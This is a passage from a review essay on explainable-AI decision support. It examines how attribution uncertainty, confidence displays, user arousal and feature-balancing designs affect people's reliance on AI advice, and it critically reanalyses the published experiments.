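If the woman skips a question, its attribution could be +0.5 or −0.5, while the other nine stay the same. When a model's features interact, a missing value can also make the attributions of known features uncertain. For example, the earlier score gives 2 points only to people who take risks at work and have no money worries. If a man takes risks at work but it isn't known whether he worries about money, the Shapley attribution for his work is +0.75 if he has no worries and +0.25 if he has.

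*Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) uses a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

Evidence about outcome uncertainty is therefore of little use for predicting how people respond to an uncertain recommendation or explanation. Someone who avoids a lottery with a 40% chance of losing is showing a preference about known odds. If a recommendation has a 40% chance of being wrong, she may do better to check it, and if one attribution is doubtful, she may be able to supply the missing fact. Lammert and colleagues' participants chose between lotteries with known odds and saw no estimate of how reliable the advice or the attributions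 were, so we can't learn from their choices how people respond to such estimates.

### How suppression works

Wang and colleagues started from LIME, which imitates a model near one case with a weighted sum. Each attribution is a weight multiplied by the feature's value, so an error in the measured value produces an error in the attribution:

error in attribution = weight × error in measurement

One of their displays showed this uncertainty as a range beside each attribution. Another suppressed uncertain attributions by adding a penalty to the quantity that LIME minimises when it chooses its weights:

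Σ c(x) (f(x) − g(x))² + λ Σ (σ × w)²

The first part is LIME's usual mismatch between the model f and the weighted sum g, where c(x) sets how much each altered copy x of the case counts. The second part is the new penalty, summed over the features, where w is a feature's weight and σ is the standard deviation of its measurement error. A feature measured exactly has a σ of zero and adds no penalty. The designer sets λ, which controls the strength of the suppression.

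The penalty shrinks the weights of noisy features, and the other weights then shift to keep the total close to the model's output. In one wine-quality example, the measurements of alcohol and vinegar taint were uncertain. The penalty changed the attribution for alcohol from +2.5 to +1.3 and the attribution for vinegar taint from −1.2 to −0.5. The attributions for the three reliable features all rose, from −0.4 to −0.3 for pH, from +0.5 to +0.7 for sulphates and from +0.9 to +1.4 for sulphur dioxide.

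This method changes only the explanation. Wang and colleagues also describe a version that applies a similar penalty while training the model, so that the advice itself depends less on noisy inputs. They tested only the first version on people.

### One doubtful feature in three displays

Suppose a model with five features and a baseline of 5 recommends level 6 to a man. It has reliable information about four features but has estimated the fifth, his income, from his postcode. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

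| Feature | Full table | Top three | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (estimated) | +2.0 ± 2.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Age | −0.7 ± 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Risks taken at work | +0.6 ± 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Money worries | −0.5 ± 0.1 | Not shown | −0.2 |
| Political views | −0.4 ± 0.1 | Not shown | −0.1 |
| Recommended level | 6.0 ± 2.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The top-three rule puts income first without showing that it is a guess. Ranking features by attribution size also tends to favour noisy ones, because a bad measurement can produce an extreme value and therefore a large attribution.

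The full table shows that the true attribution for income could lie between −0.4 and +4.4, so income may push the advice towards caution. The other four features add up to −1.0, with a range of only ±0.2 if their errors are independent. The man needs these ranges to see that the advice to take more risk than the baseline depends entirely on a guess about his income, which he can correct.

The suppressed column assumes that the method cuts income to +0.8 and divides the missing 1.2 equally among the other four features. In practice, the split depends on the model and the altered copies. Risk-taking at work now has the largest attribution, +0.9, although its real effect is +0.6. The three reasons for caution shrink from −1.6 to −0.7 in total, even though the system was sure of them. Suppressing a doubtful reason for taking risks therefore makes the reliable evidence look more favourable to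 risk than it is. If the display also recalculated the range around the recommendation from these attributions, it would show about ±1.0 instead of ±2.4, although the model would be no more certain.

A stricter rule could hide every feature whose range includes zero. The man would then see four features that add up to −1.0 beside advice to take more risk than the baseline. The explanation would contradict the advice because the model would still use his estimated income. Removing income from the calculation as well would lower the recommendation to 4.0. If an input is too unreliable to show, the designer should probably ask whether the model ought to use it.

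### Showing against suppressing

Wang and colleagues first interviewed 12 people from a university as they judged wines using five chemical properties. A system predicted each wine's quality from 0 to 100, and the interviewees had to accept wines that scored above 50 and reject the rest.

People used the uncertainty ranges in opposite ways. Some subtracted the uncertainty from their estimate to be safe, while one added it because the wine might still score above 50. Another, who thought a wine's low vinegar taint should count in its favour, saw an attribution of −0.1 with a range of ±1.0 and raised her estimate by a full point, because the range allowed her to keep her own view. Suppression caused a different problem. It shrank an attribution for alcohol from −6.1 to −0.1, and an interviewee objected that the alcohol reading was still far from that of a good wine.

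In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues analysed data from 131 online participants. Each used two of five displays and judged 15 wines with each. One display, which the table leaves out, had no explanation. The other four covered every combination of showing and suppressing. On the rating scales, 1 means slight agreement with a statement of confidence or trust, and 2 means agreement.

| Attributions | Correct out of 15 | Confidence in own decisions | Trust in the system |
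|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.6 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| With ranges | 12.0 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Suppressed | 13.9 | 1.74 | 1.92 |
| Suppressed, with ranges | 13.6 | No significant change | 1.87 |

Ranges made people take 18.3 seconds per wine instead of 15.3, without improving their decisions. Suppression took no extra time. It led to significantly more correct decisions than ordinary attributions, but only when the display had no ranges. Compared with the ordinary display, no other display with attributions significantly changed how close people's estimates came to a wine's true score.

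In an exploratory analysis, the effects also depended on how well people tolerated uncertainty. Wang and colleagues measured this with three questions and split participants at the median. When ranges were shown, the more tolerant half gave estimates that differed from the system's by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for the less tolerant half. Suppression raised the less tolerant half's confidence from 0.64 to 1.86, about the level that the more tolerant half reported with ordinary attributions.

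The system's score was on the correct side of 50 for all 15 wines, so a participant who always followed it would have got every one right. The extra correct decisions could therefore have come from participants following the system more often, without getting any better at judging its advice. Wang and colleagues expect that suppression would also increase trust in wrong predictions, but they did not test this.

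Suppression changed the displayed quality score and its range as well as the attributions, and some interviewees said that the smaller range made them more confident. People may have responded to the system looking more certain, regardless of what they made of the individual features. The experiment is also a limited comparison of full and reduced displays, because suppression kept all five features on the screen and participants could move the mouse to see the original attributions.

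### Knowing how sure the model is

Most other experiments concern uncertainty about the output. In *Why not both?* (2025), 112 people judged whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. They answered, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers chose cases on which the model was right 75% of the time, with equal numbers in which both the person and the model were sure, only the person was sure, only the model was sure, or neither was sure.

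One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw the probability the model assigned to it. A third also saw the model's recall, which is the share of actual high or low earners it correctly identified. The last group saw all of this plus SHAP attributions for the case and for the model as a whole.

*Why not both?* concludes that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy, but its experiment doesn't establish that they helped people more than the prediction alone. All three groups that saw the estimates ended up more accurate than the model, while the group that saw only the prediction did not. However, the prediction-only group improved the most over its own first answers. The only other group to improve significantly saw the prediction and its probability. The two groups that saw more information had started out more accurate.

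The benefit depended more clearly on whether the person or the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four groups when the person's confidence was low and the model's was high. One of these groups could not see the model's confidence, so people were probably more willing to take advice when they were unsure themselves. When both had high confidence, accuracy fell significantly in the group with explanations. *Why not both?* suggests overreliance or information overload as the cause, but it did not directly measure either in those cases.

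Explanations had a clearer effect on understanding. People who saw them were better at naming the important features, choosing a change that would alter the prediction, and predicting the model's output. When asked which feature mattered most for a particular person, 64% of them answered correctly, while nobody in the other groups did. But they were no better at spotting wrong predictions. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, seeing a model's coefficients did not help people correct its worst mistake. Each ability was tested with only one or two questions, and no group saw a partial explanation.

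An accurate estimate can also mislead people if they misread it. When people were unsure and the model was sure that someone earned less than $100,000, those who knew that its recall for low earners was 91% switched to its answer 89% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the probability. For predictions of high earnings, where recall was much lower, those who knew the recall switched 41% of the time, compared with 57% for the others. But recall is the share of people in a group that the model correctly identifies, not the chance that a prediction is right. A model that finds only half of all high earners but never labels a low earner as a high earner has a recall of 50% for high earners, yet all its predictions of high earnings are correct.

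The format of a confidence estimate matters too. Cao and colleagues had 50 people screen images for skin cancer with help from an AI. When the screen described how often the AI would be right in 100 similar cases, people were more likely to switch to its answer if its confidence was higher, but this was not so when the screen gave a percentage. People who disagreed with wrong advice still switched to it about half the time, with no significant difference between the formats.

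More recent work has tried explaining why a model is unsure. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's fact-checking verdicts on eight claims, each with the AI's certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of which passages in the evidence raised or lowered that certainty, another read reasons for the verdict, and a third read neither. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research.

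| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.16 for overall use). Everyone could read the two documents behind each verdict, and people without an explanation opened them more often, which may have made up for the missing explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) likewise found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the quality of the explanation changed its effect.

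### Withholding explanations when the model is unsure

Cau and colleagues recommend hiding explanations when the model's confidence is low. Their 184 participants had little or no trading experience and made 734 usable decisions about whether to buy or sell shares. They always saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some decisions came with no explanation, while others were explained with three similar past days, a table of all five indicators coloured by their SHAP attributions, or a rule.

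When the model was unsure, people did best without an explanation, making the right decision 52.4% of the time. The published coefficients imply that they were right about 38% of the time with the SHAP table. When the model was sure, people were right 52.5% of the time with the SHAP table, 50.5% with the rule and 43.0% with past examples, and the coefficients imply about 38% without an explanation. The full table thus seems to have improved decisions when the model was sure and worsened them when it was unsure.

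This is weak support for a general rule. Even the best displays barely beat chance, which was 50%. When the model was unsure, the difference between the SHAP table and no explanation was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.068). The researchers had also chosen the cases so that the AI was right half the time at both levels of confidence. A stated confidence of 75% to 90% therefore did not indicate whether a prediction was correct, and relying more on confident predictions, though sensible, would not have helped participants.

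Hiding the explanation would also remove information people need to correct an uncertain input. In the worked case, the model's output is uncertain because it relies on an estimate of the man's income. He can correct this only if the display shows that his income was estimated.

People also need to know whether a fact missing from their screen was also missing from the AI's calculation. In a house-price experiment with 236 people, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, sometimes hid three of a house's ten features from the participants but not from the AI. Most people then let the AI set the price, whichever explanation they had seen earlier. That was reasonable, because the AI had information they lacked. If the AI had also been missing the three features, the same choice could have been a mistake. The system has the seven features that a guided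 explanation leaves out, but it doesn't have the answer to a skipped question. If a display omits both, users can't tell them apart.

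## Does the better strategy depend on the user's state and habits of thought?

If a guided explanation persuades excited people and puts off calm ones, an experiment that pools both groups may show little difference between that explanation and any other message. Some of the researchers who ran the lottery experiment have since looked at whether people's responses depend on their arousal, which is how activated or calm they are, whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Other researchers have looked at habits of thought. The results give some reason to think that different people respond to different explanations, but not enough for a designer to decide which explanation to show to whom.

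### Calm and aroused users

In *Human Emotions in AI Explanations*, Thommes, Lammert and colleagues (2024) used the five kinds of message from the lottery experiment and split participants at the median into a calmer and a more aroused half. They measured reliance by weight of advice. The more aroused half relied more on the advice after a guided or an emotional explanation than after none, while the calmer half relied more on it after no explanation than after a guided one. A regression that adjusted for other characteristics showed the same pattern. Splitting participants by whether their feelings were pleasant or unpleasant showed no consistent differences.

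The paper's abstract and the summary in Lammert's dissertation give the direction of these differences but not their size. Neither states whether the participants were the same people as in the lottery experiment, and the dissertation mentions only "a similar experimental structure". The lottery experiment also asked people about their emotions, so its data would have allowed this analysis. If the data are the same, the arousal finding comes from a further analysis of that experiment and is not independent support for guided explanations.

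All three differences depend on the group that received no explanation. Suppose that, by chance, its calm members relied on the advice unusually much and its aroused members unusually little. Giving no explanation would then look best for calm people, while the guided and emotional explanations would look good for aroused people. Four explanations were each compared with none in both halves of two splits, which makes 16 comparisons. If none of the explanations had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level. Because the comparisons share a control group, false positives would also tend to occur together.

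The groups were probably small as well. If the study had the lottery experiment's 662 usable participants, each of the ten groups would have about 66 people. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. It would have the same chance of detecting that an explanation affects calm and aroused people differently only if the two effects differed by about 0.7 standard deviations.

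The differences Lammert reports are between showing an explanation and showing none. They don't establish the abstract's conclusion that aroused people respond best to guided explanations, because they don't show whether aroused people do better with three features than with all of them. The researchers also didn't assign participants to be aroused or calm, so the two groups may have differed in age, education or confidence with numbers, any of which could have changed how they responded.

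When Schütze and colleagues propose a system that monitors arousal, they take the finding to mean that calm people need explanations less. But the study measured how far people followed advice, which doesn't show how much they needed explanations. A calm person who reads three reasons and keeps her own choice may have needed those reasons to judge the advice.

### Angry users

In a later online experiment for *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?*, Lammert (2025) tried to make every participant angry before a decision task. Some participants first received a nudge, an instruction to stay neutral and approach the experiment objectively and analytically, and the others did not. The system then gave its advice with a guided explanation, an emotional explanation or no explanation, which made six groups.

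Participants relied more on the advice when they received either explanation, and the nudge was also associated with more reliance. Reliance appeared to be higher with both a nudge and an explanation than with an explanation alone. Lammert's dissertation summarises these results without effect sizes and presents them as consistent with the earlier finding about aroused people.

Everyone in the anger experiment went through the procedure meant to cause anger, so it can't show that explanations work differently on angry people. The guided explanation also seemed to increase reliance in the lottery experiment, where nobody had tried to make participants angry. An explanation that slightly increased everyone's reliance would produce both results.

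The same account doesn't explain the nudge as easily. If the nudge works by calming people, the 2024 finding implies that a guided explanation should help less after it, and perhaps reduce reliance. Lammert's summary contains no such reversal. The nudge may have worked without reducing arousal, for example by prompting people to take the task seriously.

### Moderate arousal

Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure* describes a third experiment, *User Arousal and Advice Taking* (2026), by Pape, Lammert and Thommes. Its 73 participants imagined situations meant to put them in different emotional states, then worked on a task that was solvable for one group and unsolvable for the other. The researchers measured participants' heart rates and asked them how they felt. People with low or high arousal followed the AI's recommendations more often than people with moderate arousal.

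The university's account gives no effect sizes, but 73 people is a small sample for a claim about the shape of a curve. If a third of them were moderately aroused and 70% of the rest followed the advice, the moderate group's rate would have to be about 33 percentage points lower for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Showing a U-shape also requires evidence that reliance falls and then rises as arousal increases, and in a small sample a curve that falls and then levels off can look much the same.

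A median split, as in the 2024 study, could not have shown this pattern. Suppose people fall into three equal groups, and 70% of the calm, 50% of the moderately aroused and 70% of the highly aroused follow the advice. A median split puts half of the moderate group on each side, so about 63% of the people on each side follow the advice, and arousal seems to make no difference.

The two findings could still both be true, because the 2024 study tested which message works best at a given level of arousal, while the 2026 study measured how arousal relates to following advice. What counts as "high" arousal also depends on the sample. Someone in the more aroused half of an ordinary online study may be no more aroused than a moderately aroused person in an experiment designed to frustrate people. If so, the people who followed advice least in 2026 may resemble those who responded to explanations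 in 2024. They might resist advice without reasons but accept it when they see the reasons. No experiment has yet tested this.

Pape and colleagues suggest that moderately aroused people examine recommendations more critically. If so, they should reject wrong advice more often than right advice, but the university reports only that they followed advice less. They may have examined it carefully or just preferred their own answers.

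### Predicting a suitable explanation

Schütze, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Static Socio-demographic and Individual Factors for Generating Explanations in XAI*, tried to choose an explanation based on what a system might know about a user in advance. They first looked for characteristics related to taking advice, and found users' risk scores, their ratings of their own mathematical ability, and the distance and direction of the advice from their first choice. Distance and direction describe the disagreement between the user and the system, so a designer can't know them from a user profile alone.

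Schütze and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which explanation would suit each person. It was more accurate when they used factors that change during the interaction as well as fixed ones, but it overfitted, learning quirks of the people in its training data and failing to generalise to others. Dividing the data by nationality gave better results on new cases, which they take as a sign that nationality affects the prediction of advice-taking.

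Models often overfit when they have many characteristics to choose from and data on few people. The classifier's task was probably also harder than it looks. If each participant saw only one message, as in the lottery experiment, the data don't show which message would have suited that person best. Someone who followed the advice after a guided explanation might have followed it after any of the five messages. The classifier would have to infer the best message for each person from other people's reactions, which differed little between messages in the lottery experiment.

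Knowing who tends to take advice also isn't enough to choose which explanation to give them. For example, people confident in maths might follow advice 70% of the time with a guided explanation and 60% with a transparent one, while less confident people might follow it 50% and 40% of the time. Confidence would predict reliance well, but the guided explanation would produce more reliance in both groups. Adapting the explanation to the user helps only if the better explanation differs between users.

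### People who enjoy thinking

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, report such a reversal. They reanalysed two of their own studies, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 judged job applicants. An AI gave a prediction and its confidence. Some participants saw a local explanation, which showed how features affected the case being judged, and others saw what the researchers call a model-centric one. Participants also answered six questions about their need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. The researchers classed them as low or high relative to the median score.

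The labels don't quite match the explanations. In the loan study, the model-centric explanation came from Anchors, so the study was closer to comparing feature attributions with a short set of features sufficient for the prediction than to comparing an explanation of one case with an explanation of the whole model.

The table shows how often people followed the AI, calculated from the published coefficients. The last two rows are for the hiring task only.

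| Situation | Model-centric | Local |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, low confidence | 49% | 59% |
| AI right, high confidence | 73% | 81% |
| AI wrong, low confidence, low need for cognition | 81% | 62% |
| AI wrong, low confidence, high need for cognition | 67% | 80% |

When the AI was right, local explanations led more people to the correct answer (p = 0.030), and high confidence had a larger effect. When the AI was wrong and unsure, local explanations seemed to protect people who get less enjoyment from thinking and mislead those who get more. Cau and Spano suggest that concrete detail keeps the first group grounded, while the second group thinks harder about the explanation and finds ways to justify the AI's mistake.

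The evidence for the reversal comes from 133 decisions (p = 0.041). The protective effect among people with low need for cognition is not significant by itself (p = 0.10), and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives p ≈ 0.2 for the harmful effect among the others. The number of decisions is also puzzling, because the loan study alone showed each person two wrong predictions with low confidence, which should have produced 292 decisions. The analysis may have left out people with middling scores, since a label on the results refers to the "tails" of need for cognition, although the reported method was a median split.

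The article's text also gives much lower rates of following wrong advice than the table above, though with the same reversal: 28% and 11% for people with low need for cognition, and 17% and 24% for the others. The article does not explain the difference. The lower figures might describe the loan task or some average of the two tasks.

Cau and Spano call their analysis confirmatory, but they had already analysed both data sets. Their original studies had found little effect of need for cognition, which had no overall effect on accuracy in the loan study and did not reduce overreliance in the hiring study. A new sample would provide a much stronger test.

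Median splits weaken this kind of evidence, including the earlier result on tolerance of uncertainty. They put people with nearly identical scores in opposite groups if the median falls between them, and they treat someone just above the median the same as the highest scorer. If the trait follows a bell curve and has a linear effect, the split loses about as much precision as discarding 36% of the participants.

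### What people prefer to read

The answer is different when the measure is users' preferences rather than their reliance. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 698 people in the United States to imagine receiving a decision from an AI and to rank six explanations of it. Each person read one of six scenarios, which included a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation.

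A complete explanation listed all the causes. Four others were selective and gave only a minimum. The counterfactual one described a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. One contrastive explanation compared the person with someone who had received the opposite decision, and another compared her with her own past. The fourth selective explanation compared her with a similar person who had received the same decision. The sixth explanation made that same comparison in full detail.

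Across all the scenarios, people ranked the complete explanation highest for detail, clarity, usefulness, trust and overall preference, even though they found it harder to pick out the important information. In the refused loan scenario, however, the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with an approved customer were the most popular, perhaps because they pointed to something the applicant could change.

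Personal traits explained little, and how much an explanation helped people grasp the decision mattered far more. Ahn and colleagues measured decision-making styles and traced their links to the rankings through people's motivation, opportunity and ability to make sense of the decision. "Rational" decision-makers, who search thoroughly for information, rated their ability slightly higher, with a standardised coefficient of 0.07. The link from ability to finding the counterfactual explanation understandable had a size of 0.09. The product is 0.006, so by this route a person one standard deviation more rational than average would differ by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation in how understandable she found the explanation.

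Written comments also suggest that people liked explanations that matched their beliefs. In 135 responses, participants judged an explanation by whether it mentioned a feature they considered important or unnecessary. In the loan scenario, some were sure that employment or income was what mattered. People would probably like a guided explanation that fit such beliefs. But participants only ranked explanations and made no decisions, so the study didn't test whether the explanations people prefer help them decide.

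### Following advice and deciding better

The arousal and anger studies measured reliance, not how good people's decisions were. A system that steered users towards the state in which they rely on advice most would do harm whenever the advice was worse than their own judgement.

*Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* distinguished appropriate from inappropriate reliance in an experiment that varied how mentally demanding the decisions were. People relied on the AI appropriately when the workload was low and tended to overrely on it when the workload was high. Explanations had no significant effect in either case. Making the task easier may therefore help a user under strain more than changing the explanation would.

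An adaptive system would also have to recognise the user's state. In an early study from the lottery team that Lammert summarises, heart rate rose more in people made anxious than in people made happy, but software that read their facial expressions could not detect the difference. Such errors quickly reduce the benefit of adapting. Suppose half of all users are aroused and follow advice 10 points more often with a guided explanation than with none, while the calm half follow it 10 points less often. A system that always identified the user's state would raise reliance by 5 points compared with giving everyone the same message. At 70% accuracy the gain would be 2 points, and at 50% there would be none.

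## Can risk-seeking and risk-averse features be balanced in one presentation?

In 2025, some of the lottery researchers (Schütze and colleagues) proposed a system that would combine the guided and transparent explanations. It would show users every feature, but adapt the features' "distribution" so that the risk-seeking and risk-averse ones balance. The researchers don't explain how the system would do this. Some methods would give users an accurate picture of the evidence, while others would hide which way most of it points.

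### One feature at a time

The balancing is a small part of a larger design built around Floka, the virtual robot from the lottery experiment. The user answers the risk questions and makes a first choice. Floka then explains the features behind its proposed risk level one after another, while software reads the user's facial expression and a smartwatch measures her heart rate. The software compares each facial arousal reading with the readings in a moving half-second window:

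z = (reading − mean of the window) / standard deviation of the window

A value above 2.5 counts as a reaction. Floka goes on to the next feature unless there is a reaction, in which case Floka asks whether the user sees a problem and starts a dialogue, run by a large language model, about what the feature means for her risk classification. Floka can repeat the argument, rephrase it, draw a contrast or change the focus.

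Once the user seems to understand, Floka checks whether she agrees. She doesn't have to agree, and if she has strong reservations about a feature, the system should offer her a result that leaves it out. She makes her final choice after the last feature. It makes sense to check understanding and agreement separately, because a woman may understand that the system treats her gender as a reason for caution and still object.

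The detector may be a poor guide to when people need help, because a user who misunderstands something but stays calm would never reach the dialogue. The new system would help people like those who accepted a faulty explanation in the study by Richter and colleagues only if their misunderstanding showed in their faces or heart rates.

Schütze and colleagues left a controlled user study to future work, and no results from one appear to have been published since. In 2026, Paderborn University still described systems that respond to arousal as a future application. A test would need a better measure of success than how often people follow the advice, because reliance might fall if the system worked as intended. The design aims for moderate arousal, where people understand explanations best, but the university's 2026 experiment found that moderately aroused people followed advice less often than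 others.

### What "balance" could mean

Suppose a man gives seven risk-seeking answers and three risk-averse ones. His recommended level on the ten-question score is 5 + (7 × 0.5) − (3 × 0.5) = 7. The proposal could mean at least four things for him.

| Reading of "balance" | What the man gets | Split on display | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating order | All ten features, with the two sides taking turns | 7 to 3 | Level 7 |
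| Equal space | All ten features, with half the time or screen for each side | 7 to 3 | Level 7 |
| Balanced questions | Questions chosen so that five answers fall on each side | 5 to 5 | Level 5 |
| Dropped features | Three features from each side | 3 to 3 | Level 7 |

If risk-seeking and risk-averse features alternate, users see the 7-to-3 split only if they follow the list to the end. When Floka starts with a risk-seeking feature, the running score moves between 5 and 5.5 for the first six features, then rises to 7 over the last four. Someone who stopped paying attention after six would think the evidence was evenly divided.

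Floka could avoid this by putting the three risk-averse features third, sixth and ninth. After each one, the man would have heard twice as many risk-seeking features as risk-averse ones, which is close to the true ratio. A random order would be less reliable because the first three features would all be risk-seeking 29% of the time.

Giving each side equal space includes every feature but distorts their relative importance. If Floka talked about each side for a minute, each risk-seeking feature would get less than nine seconds and each risk-averse one would get 20. All ten affect the score equally, so the man would have no good reason to pay more attention to the risk-averse ones.

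It is hard to choose questions that split the features evenly, because each feature's label depends on the person's answer. If every answer were a coin flip, only 25% of people would have five features on each side, and 34% would have a split at least as uneven as the man's. A system could force an even split by adapting its questions to earlier answers, but then everyone would score 5 and receive the same advice.

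A milder version of this reading is that a high answer could earn the point in half of the questions and a low answer could in the other half. Questionnaire designers often balance questions this way so that people who tend to agree with everything don't get extreme scores. This may improve the advice, but it would not make the man's answers less lopsided.

Dropping features contradicts the promise to present them all, though it is closest to how the guided explanation worked. The three features on each side cancel out, so the man would see features that support the baseline of 5 next to advice to choose level 7. The four missing features account for the two-point difference. Anyone with between three and seven risk-seeking answers could receive the same three-against-three display. If people answered by coin flip, this would include 89% of them, with advice ranging from level 3 to level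 7.

*Humans in XAI*, the article on the lottery experiment, suggests another way to combine the two explanations. A system could start with the guided explanation and add information only when necessary, until the user has seen every feature. The balance of the first few features would matter a great deal, because many users might never ask for the rest.

The check for agreement could also upset any arrangement Floka started with. If the man objected to one of his risk-averse features and the system left it out, he would have seven points from nine answers, or about 7.8 on the ten-point scale. If he objected to all three, he would have seven out of seven and the system would recommend level 10. Schütze and colleagues want people to be able to challenge outdated or biased data, but a user can just as easily challenge features because he dislikes the risk level they support.

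### The same man under the guided rule

The guided explanation in the lottery experiment had its own rule for mixing the two kinds of feature. Low lottery numbers mean more risk, so level 7 on the man's scale corresponds to lottery 3 or 4, depending on how the designer converts one scale to the other. If Floka recommended lottery 3, the man's first two arguments would both be risk-seeking, while for lottery 4 he would get one of each kind. A one-step difference in the advice would therefore change the mix, and neither mix is close to 7 to 3.

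The article's rule for the third argument is unclearly worded, but the most natural interpretation is that this argument supports the change Floka recommends.

Suppose two men give the same seven risk-seeking and three risk-averse answers, and Floka advises both to switch at lottery 4. The first man had chosen lottery 7, so following the advice means taking more risk. He sees two reasons for risk and one for caution. The second had chosen lottery 2, so following the advice means taking less risk. He sees one reason for risk and two for caution, although most of his answers were risk-seeking.

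The wording could also mean the direction in which the first choice differed from the advice. The third argument would then support the participant's original choice, and the two men would swap explanations. The printed example fits both interpretations because it leaves out the participant's first choice. Under either, two people with the same answers and advice would read reasons that were weighted differently.

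The rule makes more sense if the second man only wants to know why Floka recommends lottery 4 instead of the riskier lottery 2 that he chose. His three risk-averse answers correctly explain this. But according to the guided message, the advice matched his "risk type", which is a claim about him as a whole. Two reasons for caution out of three would give him the wrong idea of that type. A sentence such as "These are the answers that kept your recommendation from being riskier" would make the selection easier to interpret.

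### Does mentioning the other side persuade people?

Psychologists have studied a similar choice in persuasion since the 1940s. A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions arguments against it. *Experiments on Mass Communication* (Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, 1949) describes a study in which American soldiers listened to radio talks arguing that the war with Japan would be long. The two-sided talk worked better on soldiers who had expected a short war, and the one-sided talk on those who already expected a long one.

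*How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999) combined the results of many such experiments. Two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that mentioned the opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages.

A list that alternates between risk-seeking and risk-averse features is of the second kind, since Floka would mention the reasons for caution without answering them. It might therefore produce less reliance than a list of risk-seeking features alone. Floka could add that the man's three risk-averse answers are real reasons for caution but that the other seven outweigh them. This comes closer to a refutation and also tells him how many of his answers fall on each side.

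These experiments are only a rough guide to explanations of advice. They measured whether people came to agree with a speaker, which is closer to reliance than to understanding, and persuading more people does not help them if the speaker is wrong. The lottery experiment doesn't show the effect of including opposing arguments. Most of its guided group probably saw arguments on both sides, but no other group saw three arguments that all supported the advice.

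### Evidence for and against each option

Floka would give its advice first and then present the features behind it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which doesn't necessarily recommend anything. It helps the user rule out unlikely options or think of new ones. The user then picks a hypothesis to examine, and the system provides the evidence for and against it. Miller wants people to rely on this evidence instead of a recommendation, and to feel in control of which options they explore and when.

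If the man asked whether he was a risk-taker, he would see seven answers for it and three against. If he asked whether he was cautious, he would see the same answers with the sides reversed. Miller's proposal requires evidence for and against a hypothesis, but not necessarily in equal amounts.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this using *weight of evidence*, a standard measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis:

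weight of evidence = log [Pr(fact, if the hypothesis is true) / Pr(fact, if it is false)]

Positive values support the hypothesis and negative values count against it. Suppose that 60% of risk-takers give the risk-seeking answer to each question, compared with 40% of cautious people. Each of the man's risk-seeking answers then has a weight of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about +0.405 using natural logarithms, and each risk-averse answer has a weight of −0.405. If the answers are independent, the weights add up:

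(7 × 0.405) − (3 × 0.405) = 1.62

This corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1, or an 84% chance that the man is a risk-taker if the two types of people are equally common. Dropping four features to show three from each side would bring the total to zero, which implies a chance of 50%. The balanced display would therefore hide fairly strong evidence that he is a risk-taker.

Le and colleagues compared a system that showed evidence for and against each hypothesis with one that gave recommendations and one that gave only explanations. People who saw the evidence for and against made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI, but they also rejected correct advice slightly more often than people who received recommendations. This is the best result so far for showing both sides, but the system also organised the decision differently from the other two, so the opposing evidence may not have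 been what helped.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested one element of Miller's proposal, showing evidence for and against each option without a recommendation. It included two groups that Le and colleagues did not have, one with no AI and one that received both recommendations and evidence. The results were less encouraging, as showing evidence without a recommendation did not significantly improve people's decisions. Participants saw the evidence only if they asked for it, and they made little use of it.

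The results may differ because evidence can't help people who don't open it. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people opened the underlying documents more often when they had no explanation to read, so giving people less to read at first may encourage some to look further. But that experiment always showed people the AI's verdict. If a system shows neither a verdict nor any evidence at the start, users have a much harder task, because they have to decide what to look at before they have seen anything.

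Newer work develops this idea but doesn't settle whether it helps. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows positive and negative evidence for several possible diagnoses of a skin lesion. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), a long-running case study in a clinical setting, describes a similar approach, in which a system filters out unlikely conditions and gives evidence for and against the plausible ones. It contrasts this with the usual practice of "recommend and defend". Because a case study has no comparison group, it can show whether such a system suits the way clinicians work, but not whether they make better decisions with it.

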